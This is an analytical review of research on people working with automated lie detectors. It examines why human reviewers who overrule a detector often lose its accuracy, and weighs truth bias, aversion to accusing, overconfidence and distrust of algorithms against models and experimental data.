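(AI's capability) ÷ (person's capability) < (trust + 2 × overlap − 2) ÷ trust

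where capability is proportional to the number of cues. At full trust, the right-hand side is positive only if the overlap is more than one half.

For any given level of trust, this boundary and a second one divide the possible systems into three regions. Kong and colleagues call them impairment, where the person does best alone, complementarity, where the person with the AI does best, and automation, where the AI does best alone. For a worker who is right 70% of the time alone, their formulas give:

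| Overlap | Trust | Impairment, if the AI's accuracy is | Complementarity, if it is | Automation, if it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | never | below 74.8% | above 74.8% |
| 50% | 0.5 | never | below 73.4% | above 73.4% |
| 90% | 1 | below 68.0% | 68.0–70.7% | above 70.7% |
| 90% | 0.5 | below 65.8% | 65.8–70.5% | above 70.5% |

The more the worker's evidence overlaps with the AI's, the narrower the range in which the pair does best. A worker who trusts the AI less is harmed less by a weak, redundant AI but also makes less use of a strong one's evidence, so the AI alone starts to outperform the pair sooner. The level of trust that gives the best accuracy isn't always 1.

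Double-counting is a mild problem in this model. At full trust, it leaves a person at most about one and a half points worse off than working alone, so a large fall needs another explanation, such as noise or a serious misjudgement of how far to trust the machine.

Kong and colleagues then applied the model to ChatBench, an existing experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers first answered alone, then saw a response from either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and then gave a final answer. The analysis used 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers. Overall, the workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% alone to 82.4% with the AI's help, a large augmentation effect. But workers with GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. Workers with Llama were right 79.5% of the time, compared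 with 78.7% for Llama alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The estimates suggest that the main problem was too little trust in the AI. Workers gave the AI's evidence about 0.285 of the weight an ideal reasoner would have given it. The overlap was only about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, far below the 86% at which impairment becomes possible at that level of trust. When workers disagreed with GPT-4o, they ended up with its answer 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on that question. The rule followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy to 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o alone. For Llama, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the real workers, probably because they could read Llama's reasoning and reject it when it was bad.

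There is reason to be careful with the figure of 0.285 because it is based on how often the AI got each question right over as many as 50 attempts, while a worker saw only one response. Some of what looks like distrust may be ignorance of how reliable the AI was on that question. The phase diagram also assumes that people ignore the overlap completely. The ChatBench data contradict that assumption but don't show how much of the overlap people notice. The model has no term for a lean toward one answer, so it describes how reviewers might waste a detector's information but does not explain truth bias.

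### No free lunch

Letting the more confident party decide can fail as a remedy even if both the human and the detector are perfectly calibrated. Perfect calibration means, for example, that if either one gives each of a group of statements an 80% chance of being a lie, exactly 80% of them are lies. In the invented example below, a detector and a reader judge the same 20 statements.

| Number of statements | Detector's chance of a lie | Reader's chance of a lie | Truth | Detector right | Reader right | More confident party right |
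|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 80% | 80% | lies | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 80% | 40% | honest | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 40% | 80% | honest | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | lies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | | | | 15 | 15 | 12 |

The detector gives 15 statements an 80% chance of being lies, and 12 of them are. It gives another five a 40% chance, and two of them are. It is therefore perfectly calibrated, as is the reader, and each is right 75% of the time alone. Whenever they disagree, the one giving 80% is more confident than the one giving 40%, and is wrong. Following the more confident one gives 60% accuracy, which is worse than either alone. Averaging their percentages produces the same accuracy.

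Clearing every statement on which the two parties disagree would give 90% accuracy. But another set of statements can have the same pairs of percentages, with both parties still calibrated, even though every statement they disagree on is a lie. In one such set of 25 statements, each party alone is right 68% of the time, following the more confident one gives 92% accuracy, and clearing every disagreement gives 44%. The parties can't tell from the percentages alone which set they are facing.

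Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that this problem is general. Any fixed rule that combines calibrated probabilities from a human and a machine into a yes-or-no verdict will be less accurate than both on some set of cases, unless it in effect always follows the same one. A rule that sometimes beats both must therefore do worse than both on some other set of cases.

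The exception is when a calibrated party gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. It is then always right, so the other can safely defer to it. One party can therefore make all the decisions while the other corrects only obvious errors, as when an automated system makes line calls in tennis. A confidence of 95% isn't enough, because most of the 5% that are wrong may be among the cases where the parties disagree. A reader who knows that the tube doesn't reach Stansted Airport comes close to the exception, but is certain only that the traveller's statement is wrong, and the traveller could have made an honest mistake.

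The theorem concerns what a rule can guarantee in all cases, not what happens on average, and Peng and colleagues constructed its bad cases to prove it. It therefore does not show that teams usually do worse. It also assumes that people are better calibrated than they usually are, so even a reviewer with no psychological bias would face the difficulty.

Two kinds of knowledge can remove this problem. One is knowing that the reader and the detector judge independently, which normally can't be assumed when both look at the same statement. The other is a record of how both performed on the same past cases, which shows which one tends to be right when they disagree.

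*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) summarises a 2022 result by Donahue and colleagues on when a human and a machine together can beat both working alone. They divide cases into types and consider each party's error rate on each type. The combination cannot beat both parties if their error rates are the same for every type of case, or if one party is never worse than the other. The result assumes that the combination's error rate on each type is a weighted average of the two parties' rates, which excludes any gain from pooling two independent pieces of evidence about one statement.

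Even when the human and the machine are each better at some cases, the system may be unable to tell which cases those are. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) examine systems that send each case to either the human or the machine. They prove that the part of the system that chooses must be calibrated well enough to identify the cases where each is better, and that this becomes impossible when the human relies on information the system cannot observe. This is a problem because private knowledge, such as the London reader's, is one of the main reasons to include a human.

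### How different must their errors be?

If a reviewer and a detector make mistakes on the same statements, neither can correct the other. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue that a team can beat its better member only if the correlation between the two members' errors is below a threshold. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the members always err together. For two equally accurate members choosing between two answers, Guo, Wu and Yiu put the threshold at roughly the members' accuracy, so it is about 0.5 if the members are barely better than chance.

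The researchers tested the idea on 4,000 pairings of people and AI models that had sorted the same images into 16 categories. With more categories there are more ways to be wrong, and the threshold drops to about 0.2. When the researchers combined each pair's answers by confidence, the 2,153 pairs below the threshold scored an average of 4.2 points higher than their better member. The 1,847 pairs above it gained 0.3 points, which could be chance. Pairs also gained more when one member's confidence was a much better indicator than the other's of whether its answer was right.

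The pattern is plausible, but the exact threshold is doubtful. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the formula holds only when accuracy is near chance. For two parties who are each right 80% of the time, it gives a correlation of 3.2, though no correlation can exceed 1. The paper's own explanation uses 0.8 instead. The analysis also covers only rules that combine finished answers and confidence ratings. It leaves out discussion, in which one party might give the other a reason to reconsider.

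The claim that no rule can help above the threshold also conflicts with the model of Kong and colleagues. In that model, ideally combining the evidence of two equally capable judges always beats either judge alone, unless their evidence overlaps completely. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time and share 80% of their cues could reach about 71% together. When judges make similar errors, a gain still seems possible but very small, and a little noise from the reviewer would erase it.

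## What happened when people could overrule an automated lie detector?

Kleinberg and Verschuere compared a lie detector's verdicts on 310 statements with the verdicts of people who could overrule it. The people reversed 165 of the detector's verdicts, correcting 51 errors and introducing 114 new ones, and accuracy fell to chance. The study first appeared as a preprint in 2020, and the journal version, *How humans impair automated deception detection performance* (2021), reports the same number of statements, the same detector accuracy and the same drop.

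### How the experiment worked

The researchers asked people online to name their most important activity outside work in the coming week, such as a brother's wedding. Truth-tellers described their own plans. Liars saw three activities that other people had planned, said which ones did not apply to them, and then described one of those as if it were their own. Because the lies were based on real plans, the choice of activity could not reveal who was lying. Both groups knew that human experts and an automated system would assess their statements, and on average they rated their motivation to be convincing at 8.5 out of 10.

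The researchers dropped 387 of the 2,027 writers, mostly because their answers were too short, leaving 1,640 statements. Loconte, Russo and colleagues (2023) later reused these statements in *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*, which lists 857 as false and 783 as true.

The detector's word counts came from LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program that measures how much of a text falls into categories such as self-references, emotional words or words about time. Kleinberg and Verschuere fed all 93 of its measures into a random forest, a method that builds many decision trees from random samples of the data and combines their answers. They trained the forest on 1,313 statements and tested it on the other 327. It gave each statement a probability of being a lie, which the judges saw as a position on a scale from 0 to 100.

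The 586 judges were also online participants. Each read five of the test statements, which averaged about 50 words, and rated them on a slider from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive). They earned £1.25, plus 25 pence for each correct judgement. About a third of them saw no machine score and started with the slider at 50. In the free-override and limited-adjustment conditions, the slider started at the detector's score. Judges could move it anywhere in the first condition, but by no more than 10 points either way in the second.

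About three people in each condition rated each statement. The researchers averaged their ratings and counted an average above 52 as a verdict of "lie", since about 52% of the statements were lies. The preprint gives these results, with 95% confidence intervals for accuracy:

| | Accuracy | AUC | Lies caught | Honest statements cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 69% (63–74%) | 0.75 | 76% | 60% |
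| Judges without a score | 50% (45–56%) | 0.52 | 24% | 78% |
| Free override | 51% (45–58%) | 0.49 | 25% | 76% |
| Limited adjustment | 67% (62–72%) | 0.74 | 60% | 74% |

Judges who could freely override the detector did almost exactly as well as judges who never saw its scores. In the free-override condition, the preprint's count of 152 correct verdicts out of 310 gives an accuracy of 49% rather than 51%, but both figures are close to chance.

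### Which verdicts did the judges reverse?

The detector was wrong on 95 of the 310 statements, or 31%. The judges reversed 54% of its wrong verdicts and 53% of its right ones, so 31% of their overrides were corrections, no better than if they had reversed verdicts at random.

We can estimate from the reported rates that judges rated as deceptive about a quarter of the statements the detector had flagged as lies and nearly the same share of those it had cleared. A warning from the detector therefore made very little difference to whether a judge called the writer a liar.

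Judges with free control agreed with the detector on 47% of statements, and so did judges who had not seen its scores. The detector called about 59% of statements lies, and the judges only about 24%. At those rates, unrelated verdicts would agree about 46% of the time, so agreement below 50% does not suggest that the judges were defying the detector.

One hope for hybrid systems is that people can help where the machine is unsure. Kleinberg and Verschuere tested this by looking only at statements with scores near 50:

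| Distance of the detector's score from 50 | Statements | Detector alone | Free override | Limited adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2 points | 27 | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Within 5 points | 101 | 56% | 49% | 53% |
| Within 10 points | 180 | 62% | 55% | 59% |

The 60% in the top row comes from only 27 statements, and its confidence interval runs from 39% to 79%. The detector did better alone in the larger groups. These figures don't support sending uncertain cases to people like these judges, although doing so may work with reviewers who have information the machine lacks.

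Most of the drop in accuracy caused by judges came from the other statements, where the detector was more certain. The detector was right on about 78% of those, while judges with free control were right on fewer than half.

Limited adjustment lowered accuracy very little, largely because judges could change a verdict only if the score was already close to the cut-off. If they had tossed a coin for every statement within 10 points of 50 and left the rest alone, accuracy would still have been about 62%. They changed 51 verdicts, 23 from wrong to right and 28 from right to wrong. That is slightly better than random changes to the uncertain cases would produce, but with so few changes the difference could easily be due to chance.

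### Was truth bias to blame?

Kleinberg and Verschuere suggest that truth bias explains the loss. Judges who could freely adjust the detector's output leaned toward belief, moving the scores toward "true" by 16 points on average. They cleared more honest statements than the detector but caught only a third as many lies. Their pay did not favour this, since they earned the same bonus for correctly identifying a lie as for correctly identifying a true statement.

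The AUC is the best evidence that truth bias is not the full explanation, because it depends only on how a judge ranks the statements. Suppose judges had subtracted 16 points from each of the detector's scores. A lie with a score of 60 and an honest statement with a score of 50 would now have 44 and 34. Both would count as honest, so the judges would catch fewer lies, but the lie would still rank higher and the AUC would stay at 0.75. It fell to 0.49, so the judges must also have discarded the information in the detector's scores.

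When judges could make only limited adjustments to the detector's scores, the share of lies caught fell from 76% to 60% and the share of honest statements cleared rose from 60% to 74%. The AUC, which measures how well the scores rank honest statements above lies, hardly changed. The shift in these shares overstates the judges' own lean toward "true". They moved scores in that direction by only 1.6 points on average, and the researchers used a cut-off of 52 for human ratings but describe 50 as the detector's threshold.

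Truth bias could lower the AUC somewhat if some judges were much more trusting than others, because a statement's rating would then depend partly on who read it. The judges' adjustments did vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 25 points, perhaps twice the spread of the detector's scores, more than half of which were within 10 points of 50. But adjustments that varied this much and were unrelated to the scores would have lowered the AUC only to about 0.6. The judges' ratings retained less of the detector's information than such adjustments would have left.

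The detector had a d′ of 0.96, while the judges with free control had a d′ of 0.03 and a criterion of 0.69. By the formulas for d′ and c, a judge with the detector's discrimination and the judges' criterion would catch about 42% of lies and clear 88% of honest statements, for an accuracy of about 64%. The lean toward believing statements would therefore have lowered accuracy by roughly 5 points by itself. Losing the detector's information is enough by itself to explain the whole fall in accuracy.

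The preprint also reports that judges with free control moved lies toward "true" by 20.8 points and honest statements by only 11.0. Kleinberg and Verschuere interpret this as a truth bias almost twice as strong for lies. A simpler explanation is that judges ignored the starting position. If the detector gives lies an average score of 55 and honest statements an average of 45, judges who rate both at about 35 will move the lies by 20 points and the honest statements by 10, even though they trust liars no more than honest people. In the condition without a machine score, where every slider started at 50, the shifts were nearly equal, at 11.2 points for lies and 12.9 for honest statements.

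Brennen and Magnussen (2022) write in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* that the humans "removed the lie signal picked up by the algorithm".

Truth bias may still have contributed to this, since a judge who finds a story believable has a reason to dismiss a warning about it. But it doesn't explain why judges accused so many of the writers the detector had cleared. Making these judges more suspicious wouldn't have helped either, since they could tell lies from truths no better than the guesser described earlier.

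### What if fewer statements had been lies?

The Park–Levine model shows how accurate each arrangement would be at other base rates. If p is again the share of lies, the reported rates give:

Detector alone: 0.60 × (1 − p) + 0.76 × p

Free override: 0.76 × (1 − p) + 0.25 × p

The two are equal when p is about 0.24. If fewer than 24% of statements are lies, free override has the higher accuracy.

| Share of lies | Detector alone | Free override | Limited adjustment | Clearing everyone |
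|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68% | 51% | 67% | 50% |
| 24% | 64% | 64% | 71% | 76% |
| 10% | 62% | 71% | 73% | 90% |
| 5% | 61% | 73% | 73% | 95% |

The order reverses because the detector wrongly flags 40% of honest writers as liars, while the judges wrongly flag only 24%, and this difference matters more as lies become rarer.

Wherever free override beats the detector, clearing everyone without reading anything does even better, so this doesn't show that the judges were right to overrule it. At a base rate of 5%, judges with free control would catch about 12 of the 50 lies in every 1,000 statements and wrongly accuse 228 honest writers. Only 5% of their accusations would be correct, the same as if they accused people at random. The detector would catch 38 lies but wrongly accuse 380 honest writers, so about 9% of its accusations would be correct, which is still poor but nearly twice the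 rate expected by chance.

A manager who wanted fewer false accusations could raise the detector's cut-off without paying anyone to override it. The limited-adjustment results suggest that this might work much better than free override. Those verdicts wrongly accused about the same share of honest writers (26%) but caught 60% of the lies instead of 25%. Judges with free control avoided false accusations only by judging most writers honest, whether or not they were lying.

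Judges who knew that lies were rare would probably accuse even fewer people than these figures assume, which would raise their accuracy but bring them closer to clearing everyone.

### How far does the result extend?

Each verdict in this experiment was based on the average of several judges' ratings. If three judges rate a statement at 25, 35 and 80, one of them thinks the writer is lying, but the average is 47, so the statement counts as honest. Averaging therefore probably makes the judges look more trusting than they were individually. It should also cancel out some of their errors, so a lone reviewer would probably have been no better at telling lies from truths.

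The judges also had little information, as Kleinberg and Verschuere acknowledge. Each statement described a different stranger's plans, so a judge usually couldn't know what would be normal for that person or event. The researchers had also asked each writer for information that would show the writer was telling the truth, but the judges did not see those answers. Blair, Levine and Shaw found that people detect lies better when they know the context, so an insurance reviewer who can check a policy or telephone a garage is in a better position than these judges were.

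In an earlier experiment that gave people more help, Harris (2019) asked online workers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The workers saw the verdicts of two classifiers, along with each review's word-category figures and the averages for comparison. The human-machine hybrid was right 95.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the best classifier alone. Kleinberg and Verschuere describe these results as virtually the same.

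Harris's workers were much better than Kleinberg and Verschuere's judges at choosing when to overrule the machine. When they went against both classifiers, they were right 55 times and wrong 17 times. They lost most of this gain when the classifiers disagreed with each other, because they sided more often with the less accurate one.

The task was unusually easy, though. Kleinberg and Verschuere point out that the fake reviewers had never stayed at the hotels, so the classifiers may have detected ignorance of the hotel rather than deception. Three people wrote all 300 fakes, so the classifiers may also have learned their writing habits. And since nine in ten reviews were genuine, calling every review genuine would have been right 90% of the time. Harris's result shows that letting people overrule a detector freely doesn't always ruin its performance, but it is weak evidence that people can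 improve a lie detector.

Kleinberg and Verschuere's detector used a dated method. It counted words by category, which ignores their order and much of their meaning. However, the first language models to replace it were not much more accurate on this sort of text. *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*, by Loconte and colleagues, cites a detector built on Google's BERT model that reached 70.6% on the same statements. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues also used BERT in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), and reached 67% on similar statements about weekend plans. These models are now old, and a better one might be more accurate on the same 50 words. Still, *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) concludes that language-based detectors only sometimes outperform people, and rarely by enough to justify abandoning human judgement.

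A more accurate detector would not help if reviewers ignored its scores too. It is uncertain whether they would, because the judges in this experiment knew almost nothing about the detector. The instructions described it as an artificial intelligence program that had learned from some statements, but gave no accuracy figure and no reasons for its scores. They also told judges to adjust its judgement by moving the slider, which may have made leaving the score alone feel like not doing the job. A person who doesn't know whether a program is right 55% or 95% of the time can reasonably prefer their own reading, especially if they don't know how unreliable that reading is. Loconte and colleagues later ran an experiment in which judges did know how accurate the detector was.

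## Why do reviewers reject accusations more readily than clearances?

The judges in Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment accused writers almost regardless of the detector's score. Judges in a later experiment by von Schenk and colleagues paid more attention to the machine, but they accepted its accusations less often than its clearances. When they always saw its verdict, 87% of them accepted "true" and only 40% accepted "lie".

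The 2,040 judges each read one statement about a stranger's plans for the weekend. They knew that half of the statements were lies, and they earned 50 pence for a correct verdict. The machine classified 67% of the statements correctly, but von Schenk and colleagues told the judges only that it was a "state-of-the-art" lie detector. The researchers divided the judges at random into four groups of 510. One group worked without the machine and another always saw its verdict. The other two could ask to buy the verdict for 5 pence, but in one of them the researchers refused every request and returned the money.

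| | Accuracy | Statements called lies | Lies caught | Honest statements cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges without the machine | 46% | 19% | 16% | 77% |
| Verdict always shown | 56% | 30% | 37% | 76% |
| Verdict for sale | 51% | 32% | 33% | 69% |
| Verdict offered but refused | 48% | 23% | 22% | 75% |
| Machine alone | 67% | 64% | 81% | 53% |

Judges who always saw the machine's verdict caught more than twice as many lies as judges who worked without it, and made hardly any more false accusations. But they were 10 percentage points less accurate than the machine. The reported rates imply that they reversed 219 of its 510 verdicts, and that 195 of these reversals cleared a writer the machine had accused. Of the 219 reversals, 83 (38%) corrected an error and 136 introduced one. If the judges had reversed the same numbers of accusations and clearances at random, about 36% of the reversals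 would have been corrections.

Because the judges saw no scores, it is hard to separate a reluctance to accuse from a loss of information here. They had only their own reading to decide which accusations to reject, and people who relied on their own reading did no better than chance. Someone who accepted every clearance and upheld a random 40% of the accusations would have been right 57% of the time, about the same as the judges.

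### Did accusations have less influence?

The gap between 87% and 40% exaggerates how much more the judges trusted a clearance. Judges without the machine cleared 81% of writers, so a "true" verdict raised that share by only 6 points. A "lie" verdict raised the share they accused by 21 points, from 19% to 40%. Accusations changed more judgments than clearances did, but most judges would have cleared the writer without the machine.

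The machine's clearances were also somewhat more reliable than its accusations. Its "true" verdicts were right 73% of the time, and its "lie" verdicts 63% of the time. The judges had no way of knowing this, and even 63% was much better than they could do alone.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, also found that accusations changed people's estimates at least as much as clearances did. They used clips from *Golden Balls*, a British game show in which two contestants discuss sharing a prize and then secretly choose to split or steal it. Nearly all say they will split, but 46% steal. Viewers estimated the chance that a contestant would steal, and an algorithm flagged a few of the clips. When viewers saw the flag before the clip, "very likely to steal" raised their estimate by 20 points and "very likely to split" lowered it by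 14. When they saw the flag afterwards, the changes were 8 and 4 points.

These viewers were estimating a probability about a contestant on an old television show, which is very different from calling someone a liar. Still, the two experiments make it unlikely that people just ignore a machine when it accuses someone. Whether a reviewer agrees with an accusation depends on how much it changes their judgment and how strongly they were inclined to believe the person beforehand.

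### What does self-selection explain?

About a third of the judges who could buy the machine's verdict did so, and these buyers behaved very differently from judges who were shown it without asking. They followed 85% of its accusations and 94% of its clearances, a difference that could be due to chance. The team had seen similar behaviour in an earlier experiment, which the Max Planck Institute for Human Development summarises. In that experiment, 33% of judges chose to use the algorithm, and they accused 86% of the writers it flagged, compared with an accusation rate of 25% without it. They made more false accusations but missed far fewer lies.

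People who want a lie detector may be keener to accuse in the first place. Judges who asked for a verdict but were refused one accused 28% of writers, compared with 21% for judges who didn't ask. Those who ask may therefore be slightly more suspicious by nature, though the difference falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. But judges who asked for the verdict and received it accused 58%. Chance alone decided which requests were granted, so most of the rise from 28% to 58% must come from seeing the verdict.

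Von Schenk and colleagues use the buyers' behavior to reinterpret the results of the group that always saw the verdict. If 30% of that group would have bought the verdict and, like buyers, accused 85% of the writers the machine flagged, while the other 70% ignored it and accused 20% of writers regardless, the group would accuse 0.30 × 85% + 0.70 × 20% = 39.5% of flagged writers, close to the actual 40%. On this reading, most people ignore the machine, and few weigh an accusation and reject it. Because those who ignore it clear 80% of writers anyway, they usually appear to accept its clearances and reject its accusations.

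The same reasoning fits another result less well. If people who wouldn't buy the verdict ignore it, showing it to everyone should change nothing. Judges did accuse nearly the same share of writers either way, but their accuracy was 51% when the verdict was for sale and 56% when everyone saw it. A gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so some people who wouldn't have bought the verdict may have used it when it was shown to them.

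Paying for a verdict could also make people more committed to it, in which case the buyers followed the machine more closely than they would have if the verdict had been free. The researchers raise this possibility and suggest varying the price. Self-selection can't explain why judges who ignore the machine clear so many writers even though they know half of them are lying.

Following the machine didn't make the buyers very accurate either. They were right 58% of the time, though with only 160 buyers that figure could easily be several points off. Because most judges didn't buy, the whole group did no better than chance. An employer who makes a detector optional could lose most of its benefit in the same way.

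### Do people resist a confident machine?

If judges lacked a reason to trust the machine, telling them how accurate it is might help. Loconte and colleagues tried this with 373 people, who each judged ten statements about events such as operations, car accidents and missed deadlines at work. The researchers told half of the participants that a fictitious detector was 54% accurate and the other half that it was 89% accurate, and generated verdicts to match. Verdicts and participants' answers used the same scale, from −50 (certainly deceptive) to +50 (certainly truthful), and participants started from 0.

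Participants departed further from the accurate detector's scores when it was more confident, the opposite of what the researchers expected. On average, they moved "deceptive" verdicts 19 points toward "true", but moved "truthful" verdicts only 5 points toward "deceptive". When the detector with 54% accuracy was very confident that a statement was deceptive, participants' ratings ended up 40 points away from its score. Loconte and colleagues conclude that people reject confident accusations.

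However, people's ratings can differ more from confident machine scores even if nobody objects to the confidence. A participant who never looks at the machine and rates every statement at +15, mildly truthful, is 20 points from a machine score of −5 and 60 points from a score of −45. A confident score is further from most answers a person might give, so anyone who partly ignores the machine will seem to resist it more when it is more confident. The same effect made Kleinberg and Verschuere's judges seem more generous to liars than to honest writers.

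The table compares the results for the 89% detector with two hypothetical participants whose own impression of every statement is +15. One ignores the machine, and the other answers halfway between that impression and the machine's score. The final verdicts are estimated by adding the reported departures to the midpoint of each range of machine scores.

| Machine's score | Actual departure | Actual final verdict | Departure if ignoring the machine | Departure if going halfway |
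|---|---|---|---|---|
| −45 | +26 | −19 | +60 | +30 |
| −35 | +25 | −10 | +50 | +25 |
| −25 | +15 | −10 | +40 | +20 |
| −15 | +12 | −3 | +30 | +15 |
| −5 | +8 | +3 | +20 | +10 |
| +5 | +8 | +13 | +10 | +5 |
| +15 | +5 | +20 | 0 | 0 |
| +25 | −4 | +21 | −10 | −5 |
| +35 | −8 | +27 | −20 | −10 |
| +45 | −15 | +30 | −30 | −15 |

As the accurate detector's accusations became more confident, people's average verdict moved from +3 to −19, so they did take it into account and became more willing to call the statement a lie. However, their verdicts moved less than the machine's did. The table shows no sign that people resisted confidence itself, which would have pushed their final verdicts back toward "true" as the machine became surer.

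With the 54% detector, the final verdict after an accusation went from about +1 at the lowest confidence to −8 at the second highest and −6 at the highest. The difference between the last two is too small to distinguish from chance. These participants gave the machine's confidence very little weight, which is sensible when the detector is barely more accurate than guessing.

Going halfway reproduces the actual departures to within about 5 points at every level. I chose the +15 and the equal weighting to fit the results, so the match doesn't prove that people reason this way.

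Participants saw the machine's score before giving any answer, and no group worked without it, so their unaided impressions are unknown. The same averages could also come from a mix of people who copied the machine and people who ignored it.

Participants must lean toward "true" to depart further from accusations than from clearances. A participant with no leaning would have an impression of 0 and would move scores of −45 and +45 by equal amounts, but the actual departures were 26 and 15 points, respectively. Confident scores leave more room to move, which can explain why departures grow with confidence but not why they are larger for accusations.

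Loconte and colleagues also analysed the size of each departure, ignoring its direction and combining both detectors. From the lowest machine confidence to the highest, the average size rose by 13 points after "deceptive" verdicts and by less than 2 after "truthful" ones, a rise that could be chance. This difference rules out neutral participants who ignore the machine, because their departures would grow equally after both verdicts. A specific objection to confident accusations could explain it, but so could a general lean towards truth, because someone whose own impression is +15 is closer to a confident clearance than to a confident accusation. If people move halfway from that impression to the machine's verdict, with random scatter about as large as in the experiment, the average size should rise by about 12 points after accusations and by 3 or 4 after clearances.

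For the accurate detector, the halfway rule predicted that the average size of departures across both verdicts would rise by about 8 points, but it rose by only 4. This error doesn't support the idea that confidence itself puts people off.

People who saw the accurate detector's verdicts still lost much of its information. Their AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the detector alone. With the 54% detector, people had an AUC of 0.57 and the detector alone had 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance. *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* (Setionago, 2026) mistakenly reports these AUCs as percentages of correct answers.

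A shared lean toward "true" doesn't change the AUC, so it can't explain the fall from 0.90 to 0.76. Large differences between trusting and suspicious participants could explain it, but participants' average departures varied little, with a standard deviation of about 6 points. The scatter left after accounting for differences between people and between statements was about 22 points. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from participants' inconsistent impressions of individual statements, which diluted a much better source of information.

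Confidence was also uninformative about whether a verdict was right in this experiment, because the researchers assigned it at random. Dismissing a confident accusation therefore reduced accuracy no more than dismissing a hesitant one, though it would reduce accuracy more with a well-calibrated detector.

### Belief, cost, skill or distrust?

A default of believing people explains reviewers' lean toward "true" better than it explains how they treat the machine's verdicts. In von Schenk and colleagues' experiment, judges without a machine accused only 19% of writers, although they knew that half were lying. Levine could say that the judges looked for evidence of a lie, found none and went back to believing. The result is harder to explain with Street's theory that people guess from what they know about the situation, because the judges should then have guessed "lie" about half the time. But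 they may have trusted their everyday experience more than the figure the researchers gave them.

When the machine gave a confident "true" score of +45, participants moved it 15 points toward "deceptive". Neither version of truth bias predicts this, because someone who only wanted to believe the writer should accept such a score. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people may be more comfortable with moderate judgements. The same shift would occur if people leaned mildly toward belief and gave the machine's score too little weight. Participants moved the least confident "truthful" verdicts 8 points further toward "true", as they would if their own impressions were more favourable than the machine's score.

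The harm done by a false accusation could explain much of the reluctance to accuse in von Schenk and colleagues' experiment. *Lie-detection algorithms attract few users but vastly increase accusation rates* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that judges knew an accusation would reduce the writer's pay by £2. Judges earned 50 pence for a correct answer, and the machine's accusations were right 63% of the time, so a judge who upheld one instead of dismissing it would gain about 13 pence on average. A judge who cared about a stranger's money even 7% as much as their own would do better to dismiss the accusation, so some of what looks like truth bias may be concern for the writer.

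Writers' pay can't be the whole explanation, because Loconte and colleagues mentioned no consequences for the writers and their participants still departed further from accusations than from clearances. People may dislike calling someone a liar even when it has no consequences. Setionago's headline gives this dislike as the reason people undermine lie detectors, but the experiment didn't measure it. Von Schenk and colleagues asked how guilty people would feel about a wrong accusation, and found no link between expected guilt and buying the verdict. They didn't report whether guilt affected how people used the verdict after seeing it.

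There is more direct evidence that people overrate their own skill. In Loconte and colleagues' experiment, even participants who knew the machine was 89% accurate rated themselves slightly better than it on average. People who rated themselves higher also departed further from its scores, with a correlation of 0.34. However, they gave these ratings after the task, so people who had just overruled the machine many times may have rated themselves higher as a result. In von Schenk and colleagues' experiment, people who thought the machine was better than they were bought its verdict more often. Overconfidence isn't always large, though. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's viewers thought they were right 56% of the time, and they were actually right 54% of the time.

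Distrust of algorithms would have similar effects, but people followed the 89% detector more closely than the 54% one, so any distrust responds to evidence. It also doesn't extend to every harsh verdict. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which experts accepted wrongly severe decisions more readily when they believed an AI, rather than a human, had made them.

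Reviewers' overconfidence in their own skill and their distrust of algorithms can both explain why they give the machine too little weight, but neither explains why they reject accusations more readily than clearances. A default to belief and concern about the harm of accusing can explain that difference, but not why reviewers are also less confident than the machine when it strongly favors clearing a writer. At least one explanation from each pair seems necessary. To tell them apart, researchers would need to record reviewers' impressions before they see a verdict, vary how much an accusation would harm the writer, and present some of the same verdicts as a human colleague's.

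## Does the same loss appear in other detection tasks?

People who see a machine's verdict often do worse than the machine alone even in tasks that involve no deception, such as judging whether a picture contains more blue dots or orange ones. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that human-AI hybrids fell short of the better of the human and the AI alone by an average of 0.23 standard deviations. But among its 315 results on accuracy in decision tasks, the hybrid beat both the human and the AI in 140 and fell short of the better one in the other 175.

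### Who is better alone?

The outcome depended heavily on whether the people or the AI did better alone. In 249 of the 370 results, the AI did better, and the hybrid fell short of it by an average of 0.54. In the other 121, the people did better, and the hybrid beat them by an average of 0.46. Averaging the two performances can't explain those gains, since an average is never higher than the better of the two. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves or the machine.

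Another, simpler reason may be that people made the final decision in more than 95% of these hybrids. When the AI was better, the weaker party was therefore making the decision, whereas people who were better than the AI could rely on their own judgment and use its advice as extra help.

Hybrids had an average shortfall of 0.53 on tasks with only two possible answers, which include most detection tasks. They showed no clear gain or loss on tasks with several categories. This difference may reflect the choice of experiments. Hybrids beat the AI alone by a wide margin on the tasks with several categories, which suggests that many of the AIs used there were weak. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no measurable difference.

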